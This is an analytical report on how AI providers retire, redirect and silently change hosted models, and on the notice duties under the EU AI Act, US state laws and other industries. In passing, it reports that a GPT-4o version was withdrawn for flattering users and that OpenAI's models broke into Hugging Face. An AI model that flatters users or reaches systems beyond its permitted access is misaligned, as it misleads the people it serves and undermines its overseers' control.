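Google advises most businesses to use a specific stable model in live products. Its example of a stable name was "gemini-3.5-flash", one of the two names it redirected in October 2026.

| Model | Announcement | Effective date | Notice | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June | 103 days | Model shut down |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 October | 8 October | None | Go to Gemini 3.6 Flash |
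| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October | 8 October | None | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November | 1 December | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 November | 1 December | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December | 15 December | 14 days | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

The November and December dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies entries from Google's changelog. Google also keeps a separate deprecations page, so some customers may have known before these dates.

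Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use only on 13 August. If the email-handling shop from the earlier sections had adopted it that day, the shop could have used the model for eight weeks. Gemini 4 Argon will have lasted nine weeks. A shop that needs a month to test and adjust its four model calls would spend about half of each model's life preparing to use it.

Google's notices have become more informative. In November, Google listed the changes that could break customers' software, including the removal of some settings. In December, it warned that Gemini 4 Carbon may reason for longer than Argon on hard tasks, which increases cost and response time, and told customers which limits to review. OpenAI points customers to a migration guide for GPT-6, and its programming assistant, Codex, has a tool that can move a project to the recommended replacement.

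The November warnings also show that a redirect does not always keep a product running, because a request written for Gemini 2.5 Pro may contain settings that Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer accepts.

A developer planning for a retirement needs to know whether requests to the old model will fail or go to another one, and Google's answer has not matched its practice. Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about this in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's forum. The reply, written after the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, was that requests to a retired name fail, and that only the "latest" alias moves to a newer model. But in March Google had pointed the name "gemini-3-pro-preview" at its successor after 11 days' notice, three fewer than it promises for previews. In October it also redirected two stable names, so a developer who relied on the reply would have seen no error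 messages.

### What a customer can do about a broken promise

OpenAI and Anthropic offer no compensation in these policies if they give too little notice, and neither they nor Google promises any remedy if a model's answers change. Under the EU's P2B Regulation, a change to a platform's terms is void if the platform did not give proper notice. A developer whose model is retired early has no comparable protection in the policies and would have to argue that the documentation was part of the contract.

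Some companies let customers pay to keep an old model, as OpenAI sometimes does with dedicated capacity. Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* gives pay-per-use customers three months' notice, during which they can move to reserved capacity and keep the retired model for longer. Reserved capacity suits a bank better than a small shop, because customers pay for it whether or not they use it.

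Providers can also rewrite the pages that contain their promises. Anthropic's history of retirements includes an entry for 13 August 2025 that recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, although that model came out more than a year later. The updated recommendation helps customers migrating now, but the entry no longer shows what Anthropic told customers at the time, so a customer in a dispute would need its own copy of the original.

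### Limits on testing

Contracts may also restrict the tests that would reveal a change. Abraham and Bucknall examined the terms of nine model providers and found that six restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly, prohibiting use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, prohibit certain competitive uses in language that could extend to benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

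The count of six therefore depends on reading the clauses broadly. A shop that runs its own old emails through a model to check whether its answers have changed is not building a competing product, and a provider would struggle to argue otherwise. The clauses are a greater problem for researchers who compare providers and publish the results.

Anthropic has used such a clause. In July 2025 it withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an ordinary customer. Providers' promises of notice, including Anthropic's 60 days, cover the retirement of a model for everyone but not the withdrawal of one customer's access.

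A technical change may restrict testing more than the contracts do. The cheapest detection method that needs only a model's text output, described in the previous section, requires setting the model to always choose its most likely word. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a customer changes that setting, and the API version of 21 October 2026 removed it. Google deprecated the same setting in July and has removed it from its newer Flash models. The method therefore cannot run as designed on these models.

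### Nine providers scored

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, published in August 2026, measures what providers disclose about changes after release. Its 29 questions cover subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety testing. The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot, so two of the questions did not apply to them. Measuring each company against the maximum it could score raises the average slightly, to 45.0%, and puts Cohere (62.9%) just ahead of OpenAI (62.2%).

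| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Flags changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
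| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders link a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The fifth row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall write "four of nine" in the text but give the score as three of nine. Either way, most providers announce new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models.

OpenAI published detailed safety results for two GPT-5 systems, "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but did not specify which snapshot it had tested. Customers therefore cannot tell whether the results apply to the snapshot they buy, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the released version. It stated that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.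 Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that the API serves the snapshot it tested.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. This matters more for the ranking, where one or two points separate some neighbouring companies. It matters little for the rows at zero, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples and recorded the near misses.

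The scorecard also credits companies for promises whether or not they keep them. One question covers the minimum notice period in days, so OpenAI's three-month notice for GPT-4o would not by itself lower its score. Much of the evidence dates from May 2026, before Google redirected its stable names.

The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It rates major developers on a much wider range of subjects, and Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure after release was among the developers' weakest areas. The index is not fully independent confirmation, since Abraham and Bucknall drew some of their questions from it.

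### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

The policies in the first table cover APIs. ChatGPT users had no such protection in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from the chatbot at once. VentureBeat reported widespread confusion and disrupted work. After complaints, OpenAI restored several models, including GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

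Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised users ample notice if the company retired GPT-4o again, according to Nairametrics (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, 15 days later. It told customers that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

OpenAI gave customers with business contracts more time. Companies and universities could keep GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, nine weeks after the announcement, and API customers kept it throughout 2026. Complaints brought the model back after OpenAI removed it in August, but most of the users who complained got only six more months.

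### Why providers retire models

Providers retire old models mainly to free computing capacity. A provider has to keep a model's weights loaded on chips to answer requests promptly, so chips reserved for an old version with few users cannot serve a new one with many. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases. On 18 September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already been using them, saying this would help it keep enough capacity. It also said the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, but six weeks later it deprecated two of them.

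OpenAI gives more general reasons. In an email to customers, which a user posted on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice*, the company wrote that it was retiring a set of older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". VentureBeat linked the withdrawal of GPT-4o from the API to cost, because a newer model could do more at a similar or lower price.

OpenAI and Anthropic also mention safety, describing their newer models as safer than the ones they replace. Safety is a plausible reason for retiring GPT-4o, because OpenAI had withdrawn one version of it for flattering users, and GPT-4o's successors have extra safeguards against unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o through its API after removing it from ChatGPT, and will have done so for 11 months by the planned shutdown. Either the risk was mainly to people who chatted with the model directly,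 or safety was not the deciding reason.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models forces customers to migrate, keeps researchers from comparing models over time, and can itself create safety risks. It has committed to preserving the weights of its released models for the long term and hopes to make old models available again eventually, but has set no date. Until then, customers who prefer a retired Claude model cannot get it from Anthropic at any published price.

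## What the law requires when a model changes

A business that built its product on a hosted model can try to hold the provider to its published promises, but the provider can rewrite most of them. Some laws now impose duties that apply regardless of the provider's terms. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because it requires model providers to give information to the firms that build on their models, though it does not require them to warn those firms before a model changes.

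### What a model provider owes the firms that build on it

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to firms that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable those firms to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The email-handling shop from the earlier sections would probably count as one of these firms, since it built its own system around someone else's model.

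Annex XII, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, sets the minimum contents. These include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it fits into, the provider's acceptable use policies, the release date, the format of inputs and outputs, the licence and the training data. The annex has no entry for the provider's hidden system prompt, what its safety filters block or how it routes requests.

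A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for complying with Article 53. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the text, a company that signs the Code commits to updating its documentation when the documented information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keeping the old documentation until ten years after the model's release. If a firm requests further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, the company also commits to answering within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, with trade secrets still protected.

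The Code sets no deadline for getting updates to customers and does not require providers to warn them before a change. It entitles customers only to the most recent documentation, although providers must keep the earlier versions.

The 14-day deadline helps a customer who already suspects a problem. If the shop's monitor raises an alarm on the day the accuracy of its model calls falls from 98% to 96%, and the shop writes to the provider at once, it will still have mishandled about 41,000 extra emails by the time the answer is due.

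Providers can comply with the Act without following the Code. Under Article 53, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither company made the 14-day commitment at that time.

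### When the duties and the fines began

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the AI Omnibus, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the timetable for model providers, but it postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in areas such as hiring or as safety parts of regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties under Article 53, for new models |
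| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and fine their providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 53 for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, so makers of those systems gained 16 months. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

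A model provider that breaks its duties now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. The money goes to the EU, so a customer harmed by poor documentation gets none of it.

Customers can, however, prompt an investigation. The Commission's AI Office has opened a complaint channel for downstream firms that believe a model provider has neglected its documentation or other duties, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Such complaints will matter because the office is small and unlikely to notice a change like an edited system prompt by itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person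 team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned even of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### When a modified model counts as new

A new model needs its own documentation, while a new version of an existing model needs only an update. The Commission distinguished between the two in its July 2025 guidelines, and it treated the original provider differently from other companies.

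If the original provider trains its model further, the result normally counts as the same model, because the guidelines treat everything after the first large training run as part of that model's life. DeepSeek's retrained V4 Flash would probably be an updated version, so DeepSeek would have to revise its existing documentation rather than write a new set.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties under Article 53, only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its old emails uses a tiny fraction of that and remains a customer. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification.

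Both tests are about training. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, the guidelines do not cover many of the changes providers make around the model, such as a new system prompt, a stricter filter or a different route for requests. These changes use no training compute, so they never reach a threshold.

The Code's wording does not cover most of these changes either. A provider must update its documentation when the information in it changes. If a provider's filter starts blocking emails that describe injuries, the documentation is still accurate because the model's intended tasks, input format and licence have not changed. The EU's P2B Regulation leaves a similar gap for ranking weights.

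Article 53 does not cover redirects either. It requires a provider to describe each model, but not to tell customers which model a name now points to. When Google pointed "gemini-3.5-flash" at Gemini 3.6 Flash, it could have met this requirement for both models without telling customers about the switch.

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The maker of a high-risk system has a stronger claim on its suppliers. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the maker and each supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open.

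The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to this article, which already listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. It also made breaches of the article subject to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The article is one of the postponed rules, so it will not apply before December 2027.

Even then, the Act will not specify what the agreement must contain about changes. It sets no notice period and does not mention updates. A maker could argue that an agreement without notice of changes does not meet the article's requirements, because it cannot fully comply if its system's main component may change unannounced. A supplier could reply that the maker can test its system as often as it likes. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, which could settle the point, but companies would be free to ignore them.

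*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, offers the most detailed reading of the article so far. It distinguishes information that a customer requests from information that a supplier sends unprompted, and recommends that agreements provide for both. Updates belong in the second group, because a customer cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. Schnurr recommends that suppliers report relevant updates "when they become available", which is prompt but leaves the customer no time to prepare.

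Many makers reach a model through an intermediary, such as a cloud host or a company that sells a finished assistant. The article mentions only the maker and its supplier, and the maker may not know who else is involved. Schnurr therefore proposes that each company deal with the one it has a contract with and pass information along. This is workable, but it can shorten the maker's notice. If a model provider gives its cloud host 30 days' notice and the host takes 10 days to tell its customers, the maker has 20 days.

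Schnurr also proposes that a supplier should be able to avoid Article 25(4) by stating clearly that customers may not use its product in high-risk systems. Article 25(2), which covers a company whose ordinary AI system someone else turns into a high-risk one, already contains such an exit. The argument for adding one to Article 25(4) is that suppliers might otherwise refuse to serve areas such as medicine, or have to treat every customer as high-risk. But a model provider could easily put the statement into its standard terms, and a maker without the power to negotiate would then lose either its supplier or its rights. Schnurr would disregard the statement where the supplier knew of the high-risk use and had accepted it. That exception would help a large customer with an account manager more than a small one who signed up online. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the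 series in which the paper appeared, though the paper gives the views as Schnurr's own. Microsoft would gain from a narrow reading because it sells access to models.

### The maker answers for the supplier's change

Suppose a firm sells a tool that runs on a hosted model and ranks job applications, a use that makes the tool a high-risk system. In the firm's tests, the tool wrongly rejects 300 of 10,000 suitable applicants, including 30 of the 1,000 who are over 55. The model provider then edits its system prompt. The tool still wrongly rejects 300 people, but 90 of them are now over 55.

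The average error rate is still 3%, but for older applicants it has risen from 3% to 9%, and the firm is responsible. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to "perform consistently" throughout its life. The firm must also monitor the tool after selling it, correct what goes wrong, and report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. But Schnurr notes that a company using a model through an API typically cannot see the supplier's records.

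Pinning a snapshot does not stop the system prompt from changing, so it would not have helped. A firm can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, but it then has to run the model itself.

The change could even undo the firm's approval. Under the Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the maker's original assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Article 25(1) also makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system responsible for it as its provider, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. Read literally, this could make the model provider responsible for the hiring tool. An authority would probably hesitate to apply it this way, since the provider changed its own service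 for all its customers and may never have heard of the tool.

A firm that sells a tool before the high-risk rules apply may go on selling it without meeting those rules as long as the tool's design does not change significantly. If the model provider retires the model in 2028, the firm has to move to a successor, and an authority could well regard that as a significant change. The firm would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. With Anthropic's minimum notice, it would have 60 days to do so.

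### California, New York and Colorado

American state laws on the most powerful models are meant instead to prevent catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

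SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report. Each company therefore sets its own threshold, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that chose its threshold with catastrophic risk in mind would have no reason to count a new default format or a stricter filter as substantial, even if the change broke thousands of products.

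New York's RAISE Act will add little for business customers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it close to California's law. The revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, relies on public reports about new and substantially modified frontier models. Neither state requires a developer to contact its customers, publish a report before the release date or keep the old version available.

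Colorado's 2024 AI law was closer to the EU's high-risk rules. It covered systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers had to give their business customers documentation. If they deliberately changed a system and this created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, they had 90 days to update a public statement on their website. They had to contact customers directly only if they learned that the system had caused or probably caused discrimination, and they had 90 days to do so.

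Those duties are a poor guide to what developers must do today, because lawmakers postponed the 2024 law from February to 30 June 2026 and have continued to rework it. Even the original version would have let a developer wait three months to disclose a change to a hiring tool while customers used the changed tool to reject applicants.

### What banks must put in their contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It sets out what their contracts with suppliers of digital services must contain, whether or not any AI system involved is high-risk. A hosted model almost certainly counts as such a service.

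Under Article 30, a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function must set notice periods and require the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service at the agreed levels. The contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period long enough to move to another supplier or bring the work in-house.

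These terms are much stronger than anything in a model provider's public policies, but their value depends on what the parties agreed to measure. Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to sort fraud alerts, and the contract promises 99.9% availability and answers within two seconds. An edit to the system prompt then makes the model miss twice as many frauds. The service still meets both targets, so the supplier can argue that it had nothing to report. If the contract also required the model to catch at least 95% of the frauds in a fixed set of past cases, the same edit would put an agreed level at risk, and the supplier would have to warn the bank.

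DORA makes the financial firm responsible for obtaining these terms. A large bank can refuse to buy from a provider that won't accept them. A small payment company is less able to refuse, but it can tell the provider that the law requires the terms. The email-handling shop can't make that argument, because no equivalent rule covers retailers.

### The duties compared

| Law | What triggers a duty | Who is told | When | Does it cover a silent change of system prompt or filter? |
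|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53, with the Code of Practice | A model's release, or a change to the documented information | Firms that build on the model | At release; no date for updates; 14 days for answers to requests | Usually not, though a customer can ask afterwards |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Supplying a model or other component for a high-risk system | The system's maker | As the written agreement provides, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the agreement covers it |
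| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Before or at release | Probably not |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Before or at release, from January 2027 | Probably not |
| Colorado, 2024 text, since reworked | A deliberate change that creates a new risk of discrimination | The public | Within 90 days | Only if it creates such a risk |
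| EU, DORA, Article 30 | A development that might materially affect agreed service levels for a critical function | The financial firm | As the contract provides | Only if the service levels measure the quality of answers |

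## Change notification in telecoms, electronics and medical devices

EU law leaves each bank to negotiate notice of changes with each of its suppliers. Three other industries have standing procedures for changes to products that others build on or rely on. US phone companies must announce changes to their networks, chip makers follow a shared standard for warning customers, and makers of medical software can ask a regulator to approve future changes in advance.

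### Phone networks

Suppose a new phone company signs up 500 customers in a town where an older company serves everyone else. Nearly every call those customers make goes to someone on the older company's network. If the older company changes how its switches signal to each other, those calls may fail, and the customers will blame the new company.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone service in the United States to competition. It required incumbents, the companies that already ran the local networks, to give "reasonable public notice" of changes that affect connections with other networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote the detailed rules that year, borrowing the timetable from the earlier Computer III rules, which covered AT&T and the regional Bell companies.

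The FCC concluded that a timetable was necessary, although some in the industry argued that it wasn't because both sides wanted calls to get through. It reasoned that a failed connection would hurt the newcomer much more, so an incumbent might delay information just to inconvenience a rival. The FCC also rejected a general standard of "reasonable" notice without fixed periods, since companies would have had to litigate its meaning case by case. Under the EU's P2B Regulation, developers who need more than 15 days' notice face the same problem.

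The duty to give notice starts when an incumbent decides to make a change that affects competitors' service or the ability of their networks to exchange information with its own. A decision counts as made once the company has judged the change worthwhile, set a timetable and taken a first step. Earlier notice could lead competitors to spend money preparing for plans that never go ahead.

One competitor, MFS, wanted the FCC to sort changes into major, location and minor changes, with 18 months' notice for major ones. The FCC refused because no set of definitions could cover every change, and companies would argue about how to classify each one.

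The notice period depends on how quickly the incumbent can make the change. The longer periods below come from FindLaw's *Notice of network changes*, and the others from the amended rules in the Federal Register (2026).

| Situation | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| The change takes more than 12 months to make | 12 months, starting no later than the decision |
| It takes 6 to 12 months | 6 months, starting no later than the decision |
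| It takes less than 6 months | 10 days, sent directly to each connected phone company |
| The incumbent retires copper lines | 90 days, or 15 if no customer uses the lines |

According to FindLaw, each notice must give the date, place and type of the change, the relevant technical specifications, a contact person and the "reasonably foreseeable impact". The last item was the most disputed in 1996, when incumbents objected that they could not predict the effect on a competitor without knowing how the competitor's network worked. The FCC replied that it wanted only a rudimentary analysis and a warning to those likely to be affected. OpenAI's retirement notices, which recommend a replacement without explaining how its answers will differ, would probably not meet that standard.

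The rules give competitors the specifications of a change, a contact and time to adapt, but no right to test the change beforehand. Under the original short-notice procedure, a competitor could also object within nine business days after the FCC published the notice. It had to explain why it could not adapt in time, what help it needed and when it would be ready, and a senior officer had to swear that the objection was not a delaying tactic. The competitor could ask for no more than six months from the original notice, and the FCC set the period if the incumbent disagreed.

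An incumbent that cannot give the full notice period because of events outside its control must give notice as soon as practicable. It must explain the reason and how it will limit the effect on connected companies. A separate exception covers natural disasters and similar events.

The FCC set no specific penalty in 1996, although cable companies had asked for large fines for breaches that disrupted a competitor's service. It relied instead on its general powers, including the power to delay or prohibit a change that a company had not properly announced.

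The duty to give notice is still in force in 2026, but the FCC has largely withdrawn from the process. In March 2025 it suspended the requirement to file notices with it and the objection procedure for two years. A year later, the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) abolished both. The FCC had indefinitely delayed the rewritten sections on notice when the Federal Register published the rules in April 2026, but the earlier suspension has the same effect until March 2027. Incumbents must still post notices where anyone can read them for free and write directly to the companies connected to their networks.

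The FCC justified the change by pointing out that more than 400 filings in two years had drawn no opposing comments. This suggests that the filings had become a formality, but it is weaker evidence that the notices themselves were unnecessary, since a competitor with enough time to adapt has no reason to object. The FCC kept the notices because network changes made without them could disrupt service, including emergency calls.

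Some other protections have ended or may end. In 1996 the FCC banned incumbents from telling their own affiliates about a change before they told the public, the kind of head start that Naver allegedly gave its video service. The ban is missing from FindLaw's text of the rule, apparently because of a 2017 revision. In October 2025 the FCC proposed ending, by 31 December 2028, the incumbents' special duties to connect competitors, which would make notice matter less to any company that lost its right to connect.

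### Electronic parts

A chip maker may move production to another factory or use a cheaper material without changing the part number, much as a hosted model can change while keeping its name. A customer's product may then overheat or fail sooner.

The electronics industry handles change notification through J-STD-046, a voluntary standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body. The current edition is *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025). The earlier version, *Customer Notification of Product/Process Changes by Solid-State Suppliers* (2011), already covered how to classify changes, notify customers, handle their replies and keep records.

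Suppliers must give notice of major changes. For the chip maker Texas Instruments, these are changes that affect a part's form, fit or function, or that harm its quality or reliability (*Product change notification (PCN)*). The *Position Paper on Product Change Notifications* (2015) from ECIA, the trade association for component distributors, gives more concrete examples, including new circuits, materials, test procedures and subcontractors. It also lists any other change that could affect quality, performance or reliability, so suppliers still have to use judgement.

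The chip maker Altera sorts its notices into three types. The discontinuance periods in the table come from JEDEC's *Product Discontinuance* (2011), an older version of the companion standard on discontinued parts.

| Notice | Used for | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Process change | Changes to the product or how it is made | At least 90 days |
| Advisory | New labels or markings, updated lists of known faults | Usually 30 days or fewer |
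| Discontinuance | Parts going out of production | At least 6 months for last orders and 12 months for last shipments |

A Texas Instruments notice describes the change, the reason for it, the affected parts and the expected effect, good or bad. Notices also commonly give the date when customers can get samples of the changed part. Customers can use the 90 days to test it. For example, a company that makes heating controllers could run its own heat tests on 50 samples and compare the failures with those of the old part.

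If the customer does not reply, the supplier may go ahead with the change. The chip maker NXP treats a failure to acknowledge the notice within 30 days as acceptance (NXP's *Change Management and Customer Communication*), and Altera treats silence throughout the notice period as acceptance too. Car manufacturers have a stricter process for approving parts and production methods. For car electronics, the *Guideline for Customer Notifications* (2024) from the German industry association ZVEI recommends tests for both the supplier and the customer.

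In an emergency, suppliers still notify customers of changes, but the process is shorter. When a plating supplier's site in Wuxi, China, burned down, the chip maker Infineon moved the work to Malaysia and Shanghai. Infineon's *Product/process change notification* (2023), dated 2 February, asked customers to reply within six weeks. A separate JEDEC standard covers what suppliers should tell customers after a disaster, including the expected effect and the recovery plan.

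A supplier that ignores the standard faces no fine but may not claim to follow it, and a customer can sue only if its contract includes the notice terms. The 2011 discontinuance standard applied only to approved distributors and to customers who had bought within the past two years and either had such a contract or had arranged to receive notices. Yet O'Reilly's *Change-Notification Policies of Major Companies*, a book surveying large chip makers, found that most sent notices that met the standard, even though their data sheets commonly reserved the right to change or discontinue parts without notice. Large customers probably explain much of this, since a chip maker that surprises a car manufacturer with a change may lose the manufacturer's next contract.

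Besides notice, the discontinuance standard requires the supplier to help customers find another source and, if asked, negotiate over options such as selling its technology and tooling or storing unfinished chips for later. The stated goal of the current version, from November 2025, is still to help customers manage the disruption and keep their supplies going (DIN Media, *Notification Standard for Product Discontinuance*, 2025). A supplier and customer can agree on their own terms to replace the standard's, according to JEDEC's *Notification Standard for Product Discontinuance*.

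The last order gives customers more time than any notice period. Suppose the heating company uses 2,000 chips a month and needs 30 months to redesign its controller. It receives its final shipment 12 months after the notice, so it needs stock for the other 18 months, or 36,000 chips. At €2 each, those chips cost €72,000, plus storage.

### Medical software that changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review. This works badly for software that its maker wants to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can carry out those changes without a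 new submission. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

The plan covers only the changes it lists, such as retraining an X-ray tool on images from a new brand of scanner. Once a listed change passes its tests, the maker can release it without a notice period.

Under the guidance, a plan should describe each change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol sets out the test data, the retraining method, the scores the new version must reach, and how the maker will deliver the update and inform users. The maker does the testing, and hospitals get no right to try the new version first. However, the FDA can require the maker to explain the changes in the labelling and to notify users if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

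Urgent fixes follow separate rules outside the plan. For example, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity usually needs no new clearance if it affects nothing else. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan without a new review is selling the device illegally, and the FDA can go to court to seize the device or stop its sale.

The plan assumes that the maker controls the changes, which is not true if the device relies on another company's language model. Suppose a firm sells a tool that summarises emergency-room notes, using a pinned snapshot of a hosted model. Its plan allows a move to the next snapshot if doctors find no serious error in at least 97% of 500 test summaries. The provider announces that it will retire the old snapshot in 60 days. Doctors find no serious error in 480 of the new snapshot's summaries, or 96%, so the plan does not allow the switch.

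If the plan allows it, the firm can rewrite its instructions to the model and test again. Otherwise it needs a new FDA review, which the agency usually aims to finish in 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the firm's answers. The old model would be gone a month before the earliest likely decision. A hidden change is worse, because the firm wouldn't know it had anything to test. For example, a new filter might drop drug doses from the summaries while the snapshot's name stayed the same.

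The FDA's quality rules also address suppliers. Since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. It calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will give notice before making changes that affect its ability to meet the purchase requirements. As with banks' service levels, this would cover the new filter only if the requirements included a measure of summary quality. The duty to get the agreement also falls on the device maker, so a model provider that refuses to sign loses only the sale.

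### How far the comparisons hold for hosted models

The main difference between a hosted model and a chip is that customers can't stockpile the model. The heating company can keep fitting old chips for 18 months after the last shipment, but the email-handling shop can't buy next year's 160,000 daily answers in advance. If it pins a snapshot, it keeps the old version only until the provider retires it. Downloading a copy of an open-weight model is the closest equivalent to stockpiling, and publishing a retired model's weights would be the closest equivalent to selling the tooling. Providers of closed models usually recommend one of their own models as the replacement instead.

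Hosted models also have an advantage over both other products. A town's phone network can't easily run in two versions, so a change reaches every connected company on the same day, but a model provider can serve the old and new snapshots side by side and let each customer switch when ready. This uses computing capacity, but customers who want the new model needn't wait for the others, so long notice delays progress less than it does for a phone company.

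Chips and phone interfaces also have specifications. If a data sheet promises that a chip works up to 85°C, both the supplier and the customer can test the changed part at that temperature. No document specifies how an AI model should answer every email. Its provider can measure average quality, but an average can hide large changes, as with GPT-4's medical answers in 2023.

In 1996 AT&T listed network changes that left the connection point unchanged but could still harm competitors, such as a change in the timing of call processing. The FCC responded by basing the notice requirement on a change's effect on competitors rather than on whether the written interface changed. That test would be hard to apply to an AI model, because almost any change alters somebody's answers and the provider can't see whose. Much of ECIA's list for electronic parts would transfer more easily, because it names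 things the supplier does, such as changing a material or a subcontractor. A model provider also knows when it has changed a filter or the precision of the weights, even if it can't predict the result.

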